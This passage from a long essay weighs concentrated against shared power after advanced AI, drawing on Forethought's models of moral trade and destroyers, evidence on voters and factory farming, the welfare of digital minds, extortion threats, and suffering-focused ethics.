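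A single ruler might still reach a very good future if the arguments for the right values are much stronger than the arguments for any others, or if having a wonderful experience is enough to show you that it is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that in this case AI systems and aliens might reach the same values as humans. They find this more plausible than humans agreeing only with one another, because shared human tastes are too vague to pick out one narrow target. So the hope that any ruler would come to hold the right values depends on something close to objective moral truth, and on rulers who act on it.

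Even then, a ruler might reflect badly because nobody can argue with him as an equal. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) suggests that most of the benefit of having such equals comes from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. Having more powerholders than that helps if a rare moral view contains an insight that everyone else has missed, since one of them might champion it. But a single powerholder could find such insights without a champion by telling an AI to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this.

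A reader of *How to make the future better*, MacAskill's LessWrong summary of his proposals, doubted that sharing power would protect good debate. The reader suggested that AI designed to persuade might replace honest argument everywhere, while a wise ruler could set up new ways of testing his own views. That is possible, but it assumes the ruler already cares about being wrong.

### What a minority can get by trading

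The future could go well even if only a few people reach sound values, as long as they can trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way and barely care about anything further away, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with happiness. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes everything else, both get nearly all they want. This is moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what they care about less for what they care about more. Superintelligent AI could help by finding deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

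The gains are much smaller if everyone wants as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods. They agree more with each other than with Claudia, who cares about the environment, but they have less to offer each other because no single act of worship would satisfy both.

Such people might still share a weaker preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each wants to fill it with simulated copies of themselves, and cares a thousand times less about a good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Nobody cares about anyone else's copies. If each acts separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each person gets a million times as much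 of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

Forethought also considers someone with $100 trillion to spend, who spends the first few hundred dollars on personal needs. After that, they value a dollar spent on copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Personal needs | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
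|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people act together, each dollar that one of them gives brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good. This makes the deal worthwhile for each person, even though they care 5 billion times less about the shared good than about copies of themselves. With fewer than 5 billion people, the deal would fail. A single ruler has nobody to match his spending, so he buys copies of himself even though his tastes are the same as everyone else's.

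Getting people to act together is the difficult part. Each person would prefer to keep making copies of themselves while others fund the shared good, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that solve this problem. People might edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good so that they can't be asked to pay for it. Taxes would work, but they require a government that everyone has to obey. The result also depends on people's preferences. For example, someone who always spends a tenth of their income on good causes won't spend more when each dollar achieves more. Cooperation also helps only if the shared good is worth having, since people could agree to fund something worthless or cruel.

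A single ruler might still find partners to cooperate with elsewhere in the universe. If the universe is large enough, it may contain enormous numbers of beings who make decisions much as he does. When he devotes resources to something they all value, this is evidence that they are doing the same, so he can expect far more of it to exist than he produces himself. Philosophers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Forethought points out that it would give even a world dictator a reason to promote what these other beings also value. But he would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and care about what happens in places he can never reach, so it would be unwise to count on it.

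### Why the first share of power matters most

Moral trade can't help people with the right values if none of them has any power. A small group is less likely to include any of them, so MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to a good future. This reasoning may seem to ignore that a small group is also more likely to consist mostly of people with the right values, and that on average such people hold the same share of power whatever the size of the group.

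A small group does worse on average because the first bit of power held by people with sound values improves the future the most. Suppose that 1% of people have sound values, and that the future scores 100√s, where s is the share of power these people hold. A 1% share gives a score of 10, a 25% share gives 50, and a 100% share gives 100. A single ruler drawn at random has a 1% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 1. If power is shared equally, ten powerholders drawn at random average about 3, a hundred average about 8, and all of humanity scores 10.

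If the score rose in direct proportion to the share of power, one ruler and many would tie at 1. If people with sound values could achieve nothing without a majority, one ruler would be better. This could happen under majority rule if most voters banned something that only the minority valued. Humanity as a whole would then score 0, while the single ruler would still average 1. Broad control has the advantage only if its institutions let minorities own things and make deals.

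Trade also has to be voluntary. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) notes that there is no reason to expect people with the right values to be better at winning fights. If the strongest side takes everything by force, a world that starts with many powerholders may eventually end up with one.

### Forethought's model of moral diversity

*The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model, credited to MacAskill, to examine how many powerholders would be best. The model starts with three kinds of people. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist ideal of working to free all beings from suffering, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing life. Rivals want just as much of the universe for an incompatible goal, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers are content with a good life nearby and don't care much about distant galaxies.

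After AI has transformed the economy, an auction allocates the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the rest cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, equally rich on average, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value, which is roughly zero if there are no bodhisattvas.

Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn powerholder is a bodhisattva, q the chance that they are a rival, and N the number of powerholders. The average value of the future is then

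p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person wants the distant galaxies, and p/(p + q) is the share bodhisattvas can expect if someone does. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, a single ruler achieves 0.0001 of the possible value on average. A thousand powerholders achieve 0.09 and ten thousand achieve 0.43. The average then levels off at 0.5, and adding more people only makes the result more predictable.

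Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought estimates their share of the population by multiplying three guesses: 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to use most of their resources for good, 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those would have started from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders raises the chance of a very good future by about the same amount, until there are 100,000 to a million powerholders.

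At the top of this range, a large group of rulers does little better than a small one. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up a quarter of humanity, a single ruler averages 0.25 and a group of three averages 0.44. So anyone who expects careful thinkers to agree should see much less value in spreading power widely. If rivals are common but bodhisattvas are rare, the bodhisattvas get little however many people share power, and a good future depends on shared goods like those in the table.

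Forethought then adds destroyers, people who could each reduce the value of the whole future to zero. One might start a race through space that wastes most of its resources. Another might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Forethought estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, but calls this a wild guess. On that assumption, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. Shared goods are a reason to have more powerholders, up to about a million, so Forethought suggests an optimum between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

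Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher, partly because the model leaves out unfairness and the kind of person who seizes power. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as people picked at random from the world's population. Twenty colleagues who carried out a coup together might have so much in common that they would count as barely more than one person in the model.

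### Adding futures worse than nothing

In Forethought's model, the worst a destroyer can do is leave the universe empty, but a destroyer who wanted suffering could do much worse. To account for this, suppose that a single destroyer causes a loss of K times the value of the best feasible future. If K is 1, the worst future is as bad as the best is good. Giving suffering more weight makes K larger.

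If bodhisattvas and rivals each remain 1 in 10,000 and destroyers are 1 in a million, there is about a 1% chance that a group of 10,000 powerholders includes at least one destroyer. The table gives the average value of the future, where 1 is the best feasible future and 0 is an empty universe.

| Loss from a destroyer (K) | One ruler | 1,000 powerholders | 10,000 powerholders | 100,000 powerholders |
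|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 43 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | about 0 | −3.6 |
| 150 | −0.00005 | −0.06 | −1.1 | −14 |

A randomly drawn ruler does better than 10,000 powerholders only if K is above about 43, because a 1% chance of losing 43 cancels out a gain of 0.43. Even then, the ruler does better only because he is almost certain to do nothing important. He is probably an easygoer who leaves the distant galaxies empty, and an empty universe is better than a gamble with a negative expected value.

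At K = 43, a thousand powerholders do better than either. Reducing the number of people in power lowers the chance of a destroyer long before only one person is left. With these rates, a single ruler is the best choice only if K is above 100, and then even a single ruler makes the future worse on average than an empty universe.

But someone who seizes the world is unlikely to be a random person. If a single ruler has a 1% chance of being a destroyer, he is as likely to cause the catastrophe as the whole group of 10,000 and much less likely to do anything good, so he is the worse option at every value of K. That 1% is at the bottom of Herd's range for a truly horrible ruler, but if only one person in a million is a destroyer, it requires destroyers to be 10,000 times as likely as other people to gain control. If they are only 100 times as likely, the break-even value of K stays close to 43.

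Herd's view of human nature would also change the estimated risk with many powerholders. He puts the share of people who are sadistic towards most others at no more than 1%. If far fewer people than that, say one in a thousand, were destroyers, ten thousand powerholders would include about ten of them, and a catastrophe would be almost certain. A single ruler with a 1% or even a 10% chance of being a destroyer would be much safer.

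### Whether one destroyer among many could act alone

All these results assume that one destroyer among thousands can ruin the future and nobody can stop them. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. It could most plausibly happen if powerholders spread out through space and one of them did something terrible before the others noticed. They could guard against this by refusing to let anyone leave the solar system without making commitments that the others can check.

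If each destroyer had only a 1% chance of overcoming everyone else's resistance, the break-even value of K would rise from 43 to about 4,400. A single ruler who wanted to destroy things would face no such resistance, so the ruler's advantage would then disappear if destroyers were 100 times as likely as other people to gain sole control.

If a destroyer could misuse only their own share of resources, one destroyer among 10,000 equal powerholders would do a ten-thousandth of the damage that the same person would do as sole ruler. A group of 10,000 is about 10,000 times as likely to include a destroyer, so the average damage would be the same in both cases. Broad control would keep its much larger chance of a good future without increasing the average damage, so it would be better than a randomly drawn ruler however large K was. But the average damage could be higher under broad control if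 someone with few resources used threats to extort much more from others.

The case for a single ruler in this model therefore depends on how much harm one person can do with a small share of power. Herd expects technology to make that harm enormous, while cousin_it expects the defences to keep up. The checks that Forethought describes would help, but the powerholders would need an authority strong enough to inspect every departing ship, and they would have to stop any one of them from taking over that authority.

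## Suffering under broad democratic control

A world that shares power widely can contain enormous suffering even if nobody in it is bent on destruction. It is enough that the victims have no power and the majority would rather not pay to help them. Factory farming already meets both conditions in most democracies, and it is some of the best evidence we have on how voters treat beings that can't vote, protest or bargain.

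### The suffering that voters already allow

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, a yearly summary of United Nations data by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics. That is about eleven animals for every person alive. The total grew 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. The United Nations records fish by weight, so the number of fish killed is much less certain.

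Factory farms have no agreed definition, but the US Department of Agriculture has a category for farms that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) gives the Sentience Institute's rough estimate that factory farms hold 74% of the world's land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any one time. In the United States, the share is about 99%. Fish farms may hold another 111 billion animals, though the number could be anywhere from 39 to 216 billion.

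Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, a 2025 survey, found that between 71% and 85% of Americans considered each of the industry's standard practices unacceptable. The most unpopular was the battery cage, which still holds about 60% of the country's laying hens. Almost as many objected to grinding up newborn male chicks. Republicans disapproved slightly less than Democrats, but their average answer was still "somewhat unacceptable". Yet at least 37 states exempt "commonly accepted" farming practices from their animal cruelty laws.

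Presumably very few of these people want hens to suffer, but they want cheap eggs and never see the hens. A majority can sustain a system that most of its members say they reject, because each of them gains a little from it and the animals have no way to object.

Dictatorships do not obviously treat animals better than democracies do. The two countries that slaughter the most land animals per person are Belarus, a dictatorship, and Guyana, which holds competitive elections. Factory farming is therefore strong evidence that democracy doesn't prevent the neglect of animals, though only weak evidence that democracy causes it.

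### When voters act on their concern

Opinion polls can make the public look more radical than it is. In 2017, the Sentience Institute found that 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. The second figure is hard to believe in a country where most people eat meat. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* found only about 16% support for banning slaughterhouses among 2,698 Americans who were shown arguments on both sides and asked to explain their reasoning. In a smaller experiment with 700 people, about 20% of those who simply answered supported radical action, compared with 8% of those who had to explain their answers, although both figures are uncertain enough that the real gap could be small.

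Part of the problem is that many people don't know how farm animals are kept. The Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026* found that 55% of the 2,050 UK adults polled had never heard of farrowing crates, the narrow cages in which many sows give birth. After reading a factual description, more respondents wanted to ban the crates than to allow them. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* also found that people who knew more about farming practices opposed them more strongly. But people who already care about animals may be more likely to find out how farms work, so informing everyone else might have less effect than this finding suggests.

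Referendums are a better test, because the result can cost voters something.

| Vote | Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Standards for pens and cages | 63% |
| California, 2018 | Minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and a ban on selling products that break the rules | Just over 60% |
| Berkeley, 2024 | Ban factory farms in a city that has none | Passed |
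| Denver, 2024 | Ban the sale of fur | 42% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's only slaughterhouse | 35% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase out or shrink about 21 large farms | 15% |

The California results are from North Bay Business Journal's *Ballot victory for cage-free initiative will raise prices, farmers say* and Common Dreams' *In 'Loud and Clear' Rebuke of Factory Farming* (2018). The Denver figures are from an incomplete count in the local newspaper Westword. The news site Sentient compares the other 2024 votes.

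Voters seem willing to accept a modest cost spread over many shoppers. One farmer near San Francisco said her free-range eggs cost about $5 a dozen to produce, when many people were buying eggs for $3 or $4. California voted for tighter rules anyway. Voters are much less willing to close businesses in their own area. Berkeley could ban factory farms without putting any local farmer out of work, but Sonoma could not.

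Cost doesn't fully explain these votes, since Denver rejected the fur ban, which would not have affected anyone's food. According to CBS News' *Sonoma County's Measure J ban on large animal farms*, both main parties opposed the Sonoma measure, and its supporters said their opponents had outspent them eight to one. But advertising alone is unlikely to explain a defeat of 85% to 15%.

The successful measures also leave a lot of suffering in place. The animal rights group PETA opposed California's 2018 rules because farmers could still crowd tens of thousands of hens into one building. More ambitious proposals often don't reach voters. Shumway (2026), in *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals*, reports that a campaign to outlaw hunting, fishing and livestock farming in Oregon collected 104,262 of the 117,173 valid signatures it needed.

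Politicians could apparently gain votes by doing more for farm animals. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* describes an experiment in which candidates who promised stronger farm regulations could expect 61% of the vote against an otherwise equal opponent. In Opinium's 2026 UK poll, 43% of people said they would be more likely to support a party committed to farm animal welfare, and only 5% said less likely. Yet in July 2026 the US Congress was considering whether to override California's rules. Sentient's *Most Iowa Voters Oppose Bid to Override State Animal Welfare Laws* reports that 45% of voters in Iowa, the country's main pig-farming state, opposed this and 23% supported it. The likely explanation is that few people choose a candidate based on how pigs are kept, though pig farmers might.

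Europeans show the same mix of sympathy and thrift. In a 2023 survey of 26,376 people across the European Union, reported by the pig-industry site 3tres3 (2023), 84% wanted their country to protect farmed animals better. The trade site Meat-Milk adds that 60% would pay more for products from farms that treat animals well, but 26% would pay at most 5% more. How much suffering a majority leaves in place therefore depends on how expensive it is to remove.

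### Whether digital minds would be treated better

Insects may be the closest thing on today's farms to digital minds, since many people doubt that insects feel anything. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* estimates that farms will kill about 4 trillion more insects in 2033 than in 2023, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 13.3 trillion. Even the Oregon campaigners' proposal left insects out, because state law doesn't count them as animals. If an industry can add trillions of possible victims within a decade while hardly anyone notices, a software industry could probably do the same with digital minds.

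Unlike a chicken, a digital mind could tell people that it was suffering. But a system trained on human writing might say so without feeling anything, and its owner could train it to say that it was happy. Forethought points out that designers could also make digital minds that really enjoy their servitude, and that making them might still be wrong. Voters would have trouble telling these cases apart, and anyone who profited from digital labour would encourage them to believe the most convenient explanation.

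People might also sympathise with the wrong minds. On the day California voted on cages in 2018, Florida voted to phase out greyhound racing. It may have helped the greyhounds that people keep dogs as pets. People could similarly demand rights for a digital companion with a name and a pleasant voice while ignoring billions of nameless copies working in a data centre.

Polls about the rights of sentient machines have the same weakness as polls about farming, because people can express sympathy in them without giving anything up. Even if 70% of people said the law should protect digital minds, a town might still vote overwhelmingly against closing the data centre that employed its residents.

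Giving digital minds the vote would be difficult too. If every copy could vote, an owner could win an election by making a few million obedient copies. If all the copies of one mind shared a single vote, a billion suffering workers might have no more influence than one person. A court or public guardian could represent them instead, but voters would have to set it up and resist weakening it when it became expensive.

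Digital minds might be easier to protect in other ways. To improve hens' lives, a farmer has to give each one more space, but if engineers find a painless way to run a digital worker, they can copy it to all the others at almost no cost. Cheap technical fixes already help some animals. Machines that determine a chick's sex inside the egg let hatcheries avoid killing male chicks, and they are now used for about 40% of the European Union's laying hens.

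Nobody's livelihood yet depends on digital minds that are known to suffer. Berkeley's vote suggests that a ban or a welfare rule is easiest to pass at this stage, though this may also be when voters are least convinced that there is anyone to protect.

### How a minority could buy relief

People who care strongly about suffering don't have to persuade a majority if they can offer others something in return for change. Forethought argues that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority could bargain for those minds to be treated much better, as long as this took few resources.

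Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of income a year, 200 of them from suffering digital workers. Running the workers painlessly would cost 2% of what they produce, or 4 units. One person in twenty would spend up to a fifth of their income to end the suffering, and the rest don't care. If everyone has the same income, this minority earns 50 units and would pay up to 10. The owners of the workers would accept anything above 4. If the two sides agree on 6, the suffering ends, the owners make a profit of 2, and the minority pays 4 less than it was willing to.

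The table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that if the minority can't afford relief for all the workers, it can still buy relief for some. The last column shows what would happen on average if a randomly chosen member of the same population became sole ruler. An indifferent ruler would change nothing, and a compassionate one could easily afford to end all the suffering.

| Situation | Cost of ending all the suffering | Most the minority would pay | Suffering removed by bargaining | Average removed by a random ruler |
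|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 4 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| Painless running costs 20% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| Only one person in 1,000 cares | 4 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Nobody can enforce the agreement | 4 | 10 | 0% | 5% |

Bargaining removes less suffering if cruelty is very profitable or if the people who care have few resources. It still does better than a random ruler in both cases, because a small amount of compassion in a population has some effect, while an indifferent ruler ignores it. As with other moral trades, the compassionate minority must be free to own property and make deals.

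Enforcement may be the biggest problem with agreements to protect digital minds. A buyer can visit a farm and count the cages, but checking whether a data centre has kept its promise would require inspecting the software and knowing which processes involve suffering. If nobody can measure the suffering, even a perfectly enforceable contract is useless. The compassionate people also have to share the cost, and each would prefer that the others paid.

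Paying people to stop doing harm can also encourage them to do more of it. Forethought mentions that you can free a caged bird by buying it. But the sale gives the trapper a good reason to catch another.

### Threats to create suffering

A trapper who catches birds only because you will pay to free them is close to extorting you. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Unlike an ordinary trade, this leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

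Digital minds would make such threats much more powerful. Alice might be able to create a billion suffering minds for 1 unit, while Bob would pay 10 to prevent it. If he pays, he becomes a target for everybody else. If he refuses, Alice gains nothing directly from creating the minds, but she might do it anyway to make her next threat credible. Bob would be safest if everyone knew that he never gave in, because then nobody could profit from threatening him, but someone might doubt it and test him.

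Threats could bring back the extreme suffering that sharing power was supposed to prevent. An extortionist looks for whatever the victim would hate most, unlike a negligent factory owner, who causes suffering only as far as it is useful. Forethought warns that if bad things outweigh good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, most of the value of the future could disappear even if people used only a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats. Even if nobody ever carried one out, compassionate people might lose most of what they owned, since they would be easy to extort and less willing to threaten others in return.

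Forethought has not studied these threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because explaining how they work could encourage people to make them. So nobody can say with much confidence how common they would be. People who could reliably predict each other's responses might never make threats, or they might race to make the first binding one.

A single ruler with secure power has no rivals to extort or be extorted by, so this danger does count against sharing power. But it depends more on having several independent powers than on having many voters. Twenty rulers who each control a fleet of spacecraft could threaten one another constantly, whereas a democracy of ten billion people could make such threats a crime, much as existing states do with kidnapping. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Under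 majority rule, though, people who hoped to profit from threats could not veto the law, whereas they could refuse to sign a treaty between independent powers.

### Who should have powerful AI

Seth Herd opposes spreading very powerful AI partly because he thinks the winner of a conflict would probably be someone without scruples. Whoever attacks first with a new weapon might defeat everyone else, and people with scruples will hesitate. Herd compares this kind of AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. Owners of ordinary guns can hold each other in check because each gun gives its owner a small and fixed amount of power, but that stops working if any one of them can suddenly become far stronger than the rest. Giving this kind of AI to everyone could therefore produce a single ruler, and an especially cruel one.

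Herd's condition for safety, that defence must beat attack for every such weapon, is demanding. Suppose there are 20 such weapons, and each independently has a 95% chance of being easier to defend against than to use. The chance that all 20 are easier to defend against is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance for each weapon is 99%, the combined chance rises to about 82%.

cousin_it, Herd's opponent in the debate, doubts that weapons of mass destruction are getting easier for small groups to build. Only powerful countries can make nuclear weapons, and powerful countries have always been able to kill on a huge scale, as the Mongols did. He thinks the most likely basement weapons are ones that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses and computer worms. The calculation above leaves out his point that defences improve too, since it treats each weapon as either defensible or not. A weapon that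 nobody can stop today might be harmless next year, although that helps only if nobody uses it first.

He also thinks that if a handful of AI owners compete, those who care least about the public will tend to win, because money spent on ordinary people can't be spent on fighting rivals. Herd's argument uses much the same logic, and Herd agrees that a few rivals would be dangerous, which is one reason he prefers a single ruler or a small group that cooperates. If both are right about competition, the worst arrangement is any in which people have to fight for control, however many of them there are.

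cousin_it's best historical example concerns a different kind of power. He says that India suffered regular famines under British rule, which killed many millions of people, and that these stopped once it became independent. Indians gained control of their government at independence, but they did not each receive a weapon that could destroy it. A country can have democratic control over its nuclear arsenal without giving every citizen a bomb, and the same could be true of AI. (The example also shows the limits of democracy, since famine victims can vote and chickens can't.)

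One reader of the debate suggested keeping the current system, in which companies let most people who can pay use advanced AI but block uses such as making nuclear weapons. The reader would also make it much harder for a company or head of state to take control of the AI, and would let the public choose the restrictions. Herd himself says that a small group controlling AI would be much better if a democratic process directed it. He also suggests that several parties could share the surveillance needed to stop people building new weapons, using encryption so that none of them could abuse it alone. So his strongest objection, which is to everyone owning such AI, has much less force against giving everyone a say in how it is used.

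Democratic control would still need people to guard the system, and those guards might seize it. It also would not automatically protect digital minds. Voters could forbid an AI from designing viruses but still allow it to run a billion digital workers who suffer.

### Whether neglect is worse than cruelty

On the earlier scale, a sadistic ruler who spent a twentieth of all resources on torment caused 5 units of suffering. Working minds that used a tenth of all resources and suffered at 1% of the greatest possible rate caused 0.1 units. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single ruler is such a sadist, and a 50% chance that working minds suffer from neglect whoever is in charge. Expected suffering is then 0.05 units under broad control, all from neglect. Under a single ruler, the risk of cruelty adds another 0.05, for a total of 0.1.

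In this example, broad control removes the cruelty without adding any neglect, because the ruler might ignore digital workers just as voters might. Broad control would cause as much expected suffering as the ruler only if it made neglect certain. If the chance of a sadistic ruler were 10%, expected suffering under the ruler would rise to 0.55 units, far more than neglect of this kind could cause under broad control.

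The comparison is much closer if neglect is more painful. If the working minds suffer at 10% of the greatest possible rate, neglect adds 0.5 units in both cases, and a 1% chance of a sadist adds only 0.05. Broad control would then lose its advantage if it made neglect five percentage points more likely. The advantage would also disappear if there were a 50% chance that rival powers would spend a thousandth of all resources on carrying out threats as painfully as possible.

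A ruler might be less negligent than voters, because he could end an abuse with one order, without worrying about opposition from groups like the farmers of Sonoma County. But he would have to want to end it, and if he didn't, nobody could bargain with him or vote him out. Unless people choose the ruler for his compassion, we have little reason to expect him to neglect suffering less than a public that includes some compassionate people who can make deals. The exception is a world where suffering is so profitable, or so hard to detect, that those deals don't work.

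Broad control therefore probably removes most of the danger of deliberate torment, provided that the law can restrain threats and keep the most dangerous AI out of private hands. It leaves the danger of neglect roughly unchanged, and neglect could easily account for most of the suffering we should expect under either arrangement. Voters can at least change their minds. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and California has already voted twice to restrict it. But digital labour could spread much faster than battery cages did, and once it had reached other star systems, voters on Earth might change their minds too late to help most of the victims.

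## Moral views that give suffering extra weight

Voters might leave some digital workers in misery, and a ruler might make most people very happy while imprisoning others. To judge such futures, we need to know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. Some of these views make the worst futures count for more, while others imply that the best futures have little or no value.

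### Why suffering might matter more than happiness

Karl Popper gave the best-known reason for giving suffering extra weight in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that a suffering person makes a moral appeal for help, but that nothing similar calls on us to make a happy man happier. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Vinding's work, describes this as a difference in urgency, because someone in agony needs their situation to change, while someone who is calm but could have been ecstatic doesn't need anything.

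The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that a pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good. The thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* defends the same claim, and *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* suggests that it holds because pain partly defeats its own purpose, making us want something while distracting us from getting it. A bad toothache, for example, makes you want a dentist but makes it hard to concentrate on finding one. This might explain why pain is so harmful to people with things to do, but it may not apply to a digital mind that somebody built only to suffer.

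Jamie Mayerfeld, another philosopher who thinks suffering matters more, relies on a thought experiment by William James in which millions of people could be happy forever if one person at the far edge of the universe lived a life of lonely torture. Most of us would find this bargain hideous. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, discusses a similar story by Ursula K. Le Guin, in which the happiness of a city called Omelas depends on the misery of one neglected child. Mogensen thinks we object mainly to using the child for other people's benefit. If she lived in a distant country, and the city's happiness didn't depend on her suffering but rescuing her would end it, he would no longer find it obvious that she should be rescued, though Mayerfeld would.

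Toby Ord gives another explanation of Popper's example in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). The example compares removing suffering with adding happiness, but it also compares helping someone badly off with helping someone well off. Ord separates these comparisons by asking whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or bring some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person may care most about the worst off, rather than about suffering as such. That concern would still count heavily against a ruler who tormented people.

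### What a suffering weight measures

The simplest suffering-focused view uses the formula V = H − wS, where H is happiness, S is suffering and w is above 1. At w = 3, preventing one unit of suffering is as valuable as creating three units of happiness. On this view, enough happiness can still make up for any amount of suffering.

The number 3 has no meaning until we define a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness. If we measure both in hours, an hour of torture and an hour of mild contentment are one unit each, and almost everyone would want w to be enormous. On the scale used so far, which also counts intensity, an hour of torture that is 1,000 times as intense as contentment is 1,000 units, so it matters 1,000 times as much even at w = 1.

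This makes it easy to count intensity twice. Someone might give an hour of agony a score of 1,000 for its intensity, then set w at 10 because agony is so terrible, for a total of 10,000. If "so terrible" only means "so intense", the score of 1,000 already includes it. A vivid description of torture therefore gives us a reason to think S is large, but not to raise w. To support a weight above 1, we have to imagine a pleasure and a pain of the same intensity and length and still judge that the pain matters more.

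People can also confuse intensity with importance in the other direction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection"* describes an argument that the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense, and therefore equally important. Someone who sets w at 2 can accept that they are equally intense but deny that they are equally important.

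Ord thinks a fixed weight has a deeper problem. He can find only two ways to put happiness and suffering on the same scale. We could measure them by their moral importance, but then a unit of each is equally important by definition, and w has to be 1. Or we could measure how much they add to or subtract from a person's well-being. Then a weight above 1 makes sense, but it can require us to stop people from doing what is good for them.

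Suppose everyone in a society wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person would be 5 units better off, but at w = 3 the change is worth 10 − 15 = −5 per person, so on this view we ought to prevent it. A lower weight gives the same result with different numbers. At w = 1.1, accepting 10 units of suffering for 10.5 of happiness would be good for the person but still count as a loss. Ord points out that people make such trades all the time, for instance when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time.

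Benthamite, a pseudonymous video-maker, suggests a scale that Ord doesn't consider. One unit of happiness is the amount felt by the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is the amount felt by a brain built from the same number of particles to suffer as much as possible. This gives the units a meaning, but it makes w depend partly on what engineers can build. If the suffering brain feels five times as intensely as the happy one, a weight of 5 on this scale is the same as weighting happiness and suffering equally by intensity.

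Measuring pain and pleasure by intensity allows a better reply. *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* implies that a pain takes more from a person's own well-being than an equally intense pleasure adds. If so, someone who accepts 5 units of pain for 10 of pleasure may be making themselves worse off, and then a morality that rejects the trade doesn't conflict with their interests. But this reply implies that many people are wrong about what is good for them. That is easy to believe if w is 1.5, since people often misjudge such things, but much harder if w is 100.

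### When there is no exact weight

There may be no exact answer to how much happiness makes up for a unit of suffering. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Elliott Thornley gives the example of a child who has to eat five Brussels sprouts to get dessert. The child knows how both will taste, but eating the sprouts and getting dessert may be neither better nor worse than skipping both. If the two options were equally good, removing one sprout would make eating the rest clearly worth it. Yet the child might still find no clear answer with four sprouts.

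Thornley proposes using a range of exchange rates. On the simplest version of his view, the value of a life is

pH − (1 − p)S

where p is the weight on happiness and 1 − p the weight on suffering. In his illustration, p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, which is the same as letting w range from 1.5 down to about 0.67. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high at every rate in the range, and higher at some.

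The same rule can compare futures. In one of the first examples, a quiet future has 50 units of happiness and no suffering, while a crowded one has 70 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. The quiet future is ahead by 50 to 40 at w = 1.5, but the crowded one is ahead by about 57 to 50 at w = 0.67, so neither is better overall. This would remain true if the crowded future's happiness were anywhere between about 63 and 80.

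Someone unsure whether the right weight, w, is 1 or 2 can average the two. But if no exact weight exists, there is nothing to average, and some comparisons between futures would have no answer, however much we learned about them.

Imprecision matters most when a life contains a lot of both happiness and suffering. With Thornley's range, a life with 6 units of suffering is bad if its happiness is below 4 and good if it is above 9. Between 4 and 9, it is not good, bad, or exactly neutral. A life with only happiness is good at every rate, and one with only suffering is bad at every rate.

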